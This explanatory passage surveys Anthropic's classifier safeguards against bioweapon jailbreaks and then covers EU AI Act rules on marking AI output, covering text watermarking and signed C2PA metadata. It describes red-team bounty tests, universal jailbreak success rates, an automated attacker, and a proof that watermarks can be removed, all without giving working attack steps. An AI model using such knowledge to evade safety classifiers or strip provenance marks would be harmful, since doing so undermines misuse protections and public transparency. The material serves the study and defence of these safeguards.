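In the first test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a dangerous field. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which would make it useless as a product.

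The second test used an improved version with a narrower list covering chemical weapons. Of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% with the classifiers. The improved version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The rise in refusals amounts to about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase on chemistry questions, so a chemistry student would have met refusals more often than the overall figure suggests.

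The third test was open to the public for a week in February 2025. No one got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic counted 339 participants who had passed at least one question. Together, they had more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours on the test.

An answer that gets past the classifiers may still be wrong. The graders compared each answer with the output of an unguarded model, and Sharma and colleagues believe that many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores implied. In a later experiment, one kind of jailbreak lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%. A wrong answer about a weapon can therefore count as a violation even if it gives little help.

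### The 2026 generation

In many of the remaining failures, neither the request nor the reply looked dangerous by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. This was more robust but took 50% more compute to run.

To reduce computation, Anthropic split the screening into two stages. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because a flag leads only to a second check.

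In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula that scores harmfulness from Claude's activations, the long lists of numbers its layers produce as it processes each token. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model of 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

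Training averages the probe's score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't raise an alarm. About 5.5% of traffic goes on to the second stage, where a separate classifier gives its own score and software combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares the four systems. A serious failure is a jailbreak that got the system to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

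| System | Cost of safeguard (2025 design = 100) | Attempts by testers | Serious failures | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in extra computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's extra computing at roughly 1%. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but those two rates come from different measurements. Compared with the rebuilt 2025 design in the table, refusals fell by about a third.

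The improvement in robustness is less certain. The final system had one serious failure in 198,000 attempts, about a quarter of the rate for the 2025 design. But if the two systems were equally robust and their 14 failures fell at random across all attempts, the final system would have had one or none about 15% of the time. The test questions and payments also changed between the rounds.

### Testers who search for failures

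None of the testers found a universal jailbreak for the final system. The clean-run bound doesn't cover attackers, because they look for rare inputs that work, learn from each attempt, and can reuse or share a successful one. A filter that fails on one input in a billion could pass nearly every random test and still fail every time for someone who knows that input.

The public test of 2025 shows that a clean record can be weak evidence of safety. If the chats were spread evenly over the week, the first five days had about 214,000 chats in which no one passed all eight questions. By the clean-run bound, that record is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.0014%. Four people passed all eight questions in the next two days.

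In a second example, no participant in the paid test found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without the probe, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The number of hours spent on a test is therefore a poor measure of its strength unless we also know who the testers were and what help they had. For this reason, Anthropic gives some testers unusual advantages. According to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, government testers could see the classifiers' scores, which made their searches more efficient.

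An automated attacker has since outperformed the participants in Anthropic's paid tests. An October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compares it with the best human submissions on eight questions and three generations of biological weapons classifiers. The attacker beat the best submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and equalled it in the other, taking one to two days for work that had taken people weeks or months. Developers can use such a system to find and fix weaknesses before release, but human testers' failure to find any is now weaker evidence that an attacker with similar tools would also fail.

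Public tests can also make attacks easier than they would be in practice. In the 2025 test, a grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. A real attacker doesn't get this feedback, and a company can update its classifiers or ban the attacker's account.

### Setting the threshold

With a given classifier, a lower threshold catches more violations and blocks more harmless requests. The best setting depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose a request has probability p of being dangerous, a miss does harm M, and blocking a harmless request does harm F. Allowing the request costs p × M on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × F. Blocking is the better choice when

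p > F / (F + M)

If missing a dangerous request is a million times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the classifier would have to block every request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, which might include almost any question about viruses.

Anthropic made a choice of this kind when it released Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked. It reduced F by passing blocked requests to a less capable Claude model instead of refusing them. Users still objected. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the over-blocking became a running joke. Some sessions stopped in the middle of harmless tasks. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests among AI models said his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of such interruptions.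 False alarms can therefore also weaken safety if they drive people to models with weaker filters.

A better classifier can block fewer harmless requests and also miss fewer dangerous ones. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the constitution with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Everyday questions about symptoms and lab results now get through more often, while virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked. Anthropic gives no miss rate, though it reports that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous content. Without that rate, readers can't tell how much of the 85% drop came from better distinguishing harmless requests from dangerous ones and how much came from a more lenient boundary.

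### Eleven months without the filter

A classifier can only block content in the traffic it screens. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

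Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search all the messages people had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. That is reassuring, although the search relied on another model that can make mistakes.

Ordinary code can exactly enforce the rule that every exchange must pass through the classifier, but that enforcement failed here. The 2025 prototype had a smaller fault of the same type, which let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. Better training would not have prevented either fault, because neither involved how well the classifiers recognize dangerous content.

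### One safeguard among several

Anthropic presents the classifiers as one part of its protection against misuse, alongside access controls, rewards for reporting weaknesses and investigations of suspicious accounts. The company hopes and expects that these measures together will withstand persistent attempts at misuse, but says it can't promise any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers.

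The argument for this combination is that building a weapon takes many steps and an attacker needs help with most of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at all of ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Each failed attempt also gives the company another chance to notice the account.

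The steps are not independent if one jailbreak works for all of them, which is why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, questions this focus and the company's faith in its classifiers. Someone with most of the necessary skills may lack only one piece of knowledge, which a single answer could supply. Even so, thezvi finds it reasonable for now to call the biological risk low but not negligible, as Anthropic does.

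Anthropic's own investigations show that the classifiers can alert it to misuse. In May 2026, one blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Investigators followed up and found a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. They banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

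In another case, Claude Opus 5 helped draft a complete grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system. The classifiers allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen a virus. Two projects on toxins also met little interference from the classifiers, which were meant to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these researchers intended harm. It concludes that when intent can't be determined, "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm".

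A rule enforced by these classifiers doesn't meet the definition of an invariant, however rarely the filter fails, because people disagree about which outputs break the rule and each case is settled by a learned score. Labels like CaMeL's can't help, because the dangerous knowledge may be in the model's parameters, where no label separates it from the rest.

Software can enforce some related rules exactly, such as requiring every exchange to pass through the classifier or allowing only approved accounts to use a model with fewer restrictions on biology. Anthropic now favours limiting access to approved accounts for its most advanced biological capabilities, and offers verified life scientists more permissive safeguards. Checking who is asking is easier than judging what a text means, but an approved virologist can still misuse an answer or let someone else use the account.

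## Marking output as machine-made: watermarks, signed metadata and the EU AI Act

Since August 2026, the European Union has required companies to mark what their generative AI systems produce as machine-made. Following a rule like this about where content came from doesn't require judging what the content means, because software can simply mark every output. The mark is harder to detect after people have copied, edited and shared the content.

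### What Article 50(2) requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on the text, images, audio and video their systems produce, and to ensure that others can detect that the content is AI-generated or manipulated. Providers are the companies or other bodies that put an AI system on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the rule also covers providers outside the EU if people use the output in the EU.

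The article requires the marking technology to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. If a mark disappears when someone edits a text, that therefore doesn't prove the provider broke the law.

Some outputs need no mark:

- The article exempts systems that only assist with standard editing, or that don't substantially change what the user supplied. Correcting spelling and grammar is one of the European Commission's examples, and RAPS, an association of health-care regulation specialists, mentions another, the technical processing of images inside medical devices.
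- It also exempts uses that the law authorizes for detecting or prosecuting crime.
- The Commission's guidelines leave out source code, very short sequences of characters, and data that one machine sends to another without any person seeing it.

These marks are meant for software, so readers don't see them. A separate rule requires organizations and professionals who publish deepfakes to label them visibly. It also covers AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance or an editor has taken responsibility for it.

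The marking rule has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment adopted in July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Violations can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

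### What the code of practice adds

The article doesn't name a marking technique. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, set out what providers who sign the code must do:

- Images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs need two marks, signed metadata (a digitally signed note attached to the file) and an imperceptible watermark in the content itself.
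- Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens.
- Providers must offer a way to detect their marks, generally free of charge. They may restrict the detector for plain text to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, because its results can mislead.
- By 2 February 2027, providers must make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a public signal in the content that shows which detector to use.

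Providers must also test whether their marks survive ordinary processing, which under the code includes compression, cropping, paraphrasing and translation. The code calls for low error rates but sets no maximum, and companies may use their own tests until recognized ones exist. Two companies with very different miss rates could therefore both claim to comply.

By 18 November 2026, 103 organizations had signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not xAI or Midjourney. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the law. The Commission promises signatories "legal certainty", but under the July amendment such codes don't create a presumption of compliance, so a signatory could still lose a dispute over whether its marks are good enough.

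### A tournament between words

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, watermarks plain text by changing how software randomly chooses among a model's likely next words. It adds no hidden characters. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), new Claude models use a version of the same method.

Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and". The next token is chosen as follows:

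1. Software feeds a secret key and the last few tokens into a function that gives every token in the vocabulary a series of scores, each 0 or 1. The scores look random, but anyone with the key can calculate them again.
2. Software draws several candidates at random, using the model's ordinary probabilities. The same token can come up more than once.
3. It pairs the candidates. In each pair, the one with the higher first score wins, and a coin toss settles ties.
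4. The winners meet in a second round, which uses the second score, and so on until one token is left.

Suppose the four candidates are "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "damp".

| Token | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| grey | 0 | 1 |
| overcast | 1 | 0 |
| damp | 1 | 1 |

In the first round, "overcast" and "damp" each beat "grey". In the second, "damp" beats "overcast" and becomes the next token. The scores depend on the preceding words, so "grey" might win in a different context. A word such as "sugary" would almost never be written, because the model's own probabilities make it so unlikely to be a candidate.

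Averaged over all possible keys, the tournament picks each word with the same probability as an ordinary draw, because both candidates in a pair come from the same probabilities and each is equally likely to win before the scores are known. By contrast, the mask used in constrained decoding changes the probabilities. With a single key, the same few preceding tokens would always produce the same scores, which could make a text repetitive. SynthID-Text avoids this by switching the watermark off when that sequence of tokens has already occurred.

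### Testing for the pattern

To look for the watermark, a detector uses the key to recalculate the scores of the tokens in a text. In unmarked text, the scores should average about one half. In marked text, the average should be higher, because tokens with high scores were more likely to be chosen during generation.

The test is easiest to follow with a simpler watermark that has just one round. The scores then divide the vocabulary into two lists at each step, a favoured list with score 1 and another with score 0. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, of which 130 are on the favoured list. Chance alone would put about 100 there, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or √50. The result is

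z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

standard deviations above the average. Only about one unmarked text in 90,000 would score this high. The table shows how the result changes with the length of the text and the strength of the pattern.

| Tokens | On the favoured list | z | Unmarked texts that score as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 130 (65%) | 4.2 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 40 | 26 (65%) | 1.9 | 1 in 35 |
| 200 | 115 (57.5%) | 2.1 | 1 in 60 |
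| 1,000 | 550 (55%) | 3.2 | 1 in 1,300 |

The first two texts have the same share of favoured tokens, but the shorter one gives much weaker evidence. The third could be the first text after a person rewrote half of it, if the new words come from the two lists equally often.

A detector that flags only texts scoring at least 4.2 would wrongly flag about 11 in a million human-written texts, a far lower false alarm rate than those of the LLM judges that check grounding. But each company has its own key, so a service that looks for every company's watermark has to run a separate test for each. With 100 tests, the chance of wrongly flagging a human-written text would be about 1 in 900, unless the service used a stricter threshold.

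These calculations assume that the scores of different tokens are independent. Repeated phrases break this assumption because they produce the same scores each time, so a detector should count each repeated phrase only once.

### Why predictable text carries little signal

A tournament can change the outcome only if the candidates differ. With one round and two candidates, let C be the probability that both are the same token. If they are the same, the winner's score is 1 half of the time. If they differ, it is 1 unless both scores are 0, which is three quarters of the time. The average score of the winner is therefore

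½ + (1 − C)/4

If the model gives two words equal probability, C is 0.5 and the average score is 0.625. If it gives one word a probability of 99% and another 1%, C is about 0.98 and the average is only 0.505. A detector would need about 256 tokens of the first kind for an expected z of 4, but more than 160,000 of the second. SynthID-Text gets more information from each token by using many rounds, but the extra rounds add nothing when the model gives one word all the probability.

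In Anthropic's example, a sentence introduces Isaac Newton's *Principia* and the next word has to be "Mathematica", so the watermark has no choice of words to influence. Computer code also tends to carry a weak watermark, because a different symbol might break the program. The watermark is therefore often weakest in the facts of an answer, where errors do the most harm.

The same limit applies to light editing. If a person writes a 400-token press release and Claude replaces 20 tokens while correcting it, the expected number of favoured tokens rises only from 200 to 210, even if all 20 replacements are on the favoured list. That gives a z-score of 1, and about one unmarked text in six would score at least as high. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so a translated press release carries a full watermark even though a person wrote the original. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal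 new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to clean up, translate or format their own texts could end up with an AI mark on them, but for plain text the risk is much greater with translation than with proofreading.

### The live test on Gemini

Google DeepMind found no statistically significant difference in user ratings between watermarked and unmarked answers from its Gemini chatbot. It watermarked part of the chatbot's traffic to test some critics' claim that influencing a model's choice of words must make its writing worse, and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across nearly 20 million responses. In a separate study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either.

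Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a crude measure of quality, because most users never give them and those who do may not notice slightly worse wording. A test of this size would still probably have revealed a large drop in quality. It did not measure how often a detector would still find the watermark after users edited or shortened the answers.

In a report summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Bontcheva says that marking reduces quality only in very short texts. This is one reason for the code's limit of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, which its drafters discussed with major AI companies. Short chatbot replies and many social media posts can therefore be left unmarked without breaking the code.

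Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide and says this is because it has no lasting way to limit the mark to the EU. The mark contains no information about the user or the conversation.

### Signed metadata

The other kind of mark is metadata attached to a file. The most widely used format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. The code of practice doesn't mention C2PA in its rule on metadata, but IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, believes the code's measure on richer provenance information refers to it.

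Suppose an image generator makes a picture of a flooded street. C2PA marking works as follows:

1. The company's software writes statements about the picture, for example that a generative model made it, with which program and when.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if anything in the picture changes.
3. It signs the statements and the hash with the company's private key and attaches the result to the file.
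4. Anyone's software can then use the matching public key to check the signature, and recalculate the hash to see whether the picture is still the same. A certificate from a recognized authority links the public key to the company.

Camera manufacturers also sign photographs in the same format, and editing programs can add a signed record of each change.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed these statements and that neither the statements nor the picture has changed since, but not that the statements are true. A reader has to trust the signer to describe the picture honestly and to keep the key safe. The statements can also be vague. Anthropic's wording is that a file "was made or processed with Claude", which covers both a new drawing and a person's own drawing that Claude converted to another format.

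### How the two marks fail

The two marks have nearly opposite weaknesses, which is why the code requires both wherever a file can carry them.

| | Watermark in text | Signed metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Light editing | Usually survives, but weaker | The old signature no longer matches; the editing program can add a new one |
| Copying the content without the file | Survives | Lost |
| Complete rewrite | Lost | Lost |
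| False alarms | Rare but unavoidable, at a rate set by the threshold | Practically none, if keys are safe |
| Forgery | Possible without the key, by altering marked text | Requires a signing key, or a signer who makes false statements |
| What a detector reports | A probability | Valid, invalid or absent |

A watermark's ability to survive editing also makes it easier to misuse. Suppose a chatbot writes a long, accurate answer about a medicine, and someone deletes "not" from the warning about pregnancy. A detector would still find the watermark and correctly report that the chatbot was probably involved, but a reader may blame the chatbot for advice it never gave. If the file were signed, the edited text would no longer match the signature. The code therefore requires providers to test whether others can copy or alter their marks to misrepresent where content came from.

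Metadata is easier to lose, often by accident. A screenshot doesn't keep the original file's metadata, and many websites discard metadata when they compress an upload. In a *Washington Post* test in October 2025, reporters uploaded an AI-made video with C2PA metadata to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the video's description. In 2025, the publication Indicator tested more than 500 posts with AI-made images and videos on several large platforms, which labelled only about 30% of them.

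Both tests measured what users could see. A platform may keep a mark without showing it, or read the mark, remove it and add its own label, so the figures don't give the share of marks that survive. Both tests also took place before the EU rule applied. Even now, the code only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve marks in users' uploads. But it requires providers' own AI systems to keep existing metadata, where technically feasible, when they process a marked file. Providers must also forbid users from deliberately removing such metadata, although the code notes that providers can't guarantee compliance.

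### A limit on robust watermarks

Better engineering can make watermarks survive more kinds of editing, but not every kind. *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), by Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, proves that under two assumptions an attacker can remove any watermark without lowering the quality of the content. The first is that the attacker can tell whether a changed version is still as good as the original. The second is that the attacker can make small changes that often preserve quality and that, when repeated, can lead to a wide range of equally good versions.

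The intuition behind the proof is that a detector must leave most good answers unflagged to keep false alarms rare. Suppose a question has a billion good answers. If the detector flagged half of them as marked, it would also flag about half of the good answers that people write. It can therefore flag only a small share, such as one in 90,000. Someone who can move freely among the good answers will almost always end up at one that the detector doesn't flag, even without knowing the key.

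The second assumption fails if a question has only one or two good answers, but those answers have little room for a watermark anyway. The theorem doesn't establish how much work removal takes, and it doesn't rule out watermarks that survive a limited number of changes. Such watermarks can still help catch people who copy a chatbot's answer without trying to hide it, who may be the majority of those who copy.

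The result conflicts with a strict reading of the code, which counts paraphrasing and translation as ordinary processing that a mark should survive. Anthropic says light editing probably won't remove its text watermark completely, but replacing every word will. Compliance is possible only because Article 50(2) includes the words "as far as this is technically feasible".

Software can still enforce part of the rule exactly by sending every answer through the tournament and signing every file before releasing it, and engineers can verify the code that does this. Whether a detector will later find the watermark depends on the text's length, its subject and how people have changed it.

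### What a mark shows about the content

Neither a watermark nor signed metadata shows whether content is true. If a hospital uses Claude to translate an accurate leaflet, the translation carries a watermark. A reader who treats the watermark as a warning of falsehood would distrust that leaflet but not a false one written by a person, which has no watermark. A valid camera signature doesn't prove that a photograph is truthful either, because the scene may be staged or the caption false.

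A watermark also can't show how much of the work a machine did. Anthropic says its detector cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A teacher who finds the watermark in an essay knows that Claude was probably involved, but the student may have written the whole essay in another language and had Claude translate it.

A missing mark proves even less. The text may be too short or predictable to carry a detectable mark, someone may have rewritten it, or it may come from an older model or one that anyone can download and run without a watermark. Suppose half of a collection of texts are machine-made, and a detector finds a mark in 60% of those and in almost none of the others. About 29% of the texts without a detected mark (0.2/0.7) are still machine-made. To rule out a machine, a reader would need positive evidence of human work, such as earlier drafts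 of a text or a camera's signed record for a photo.
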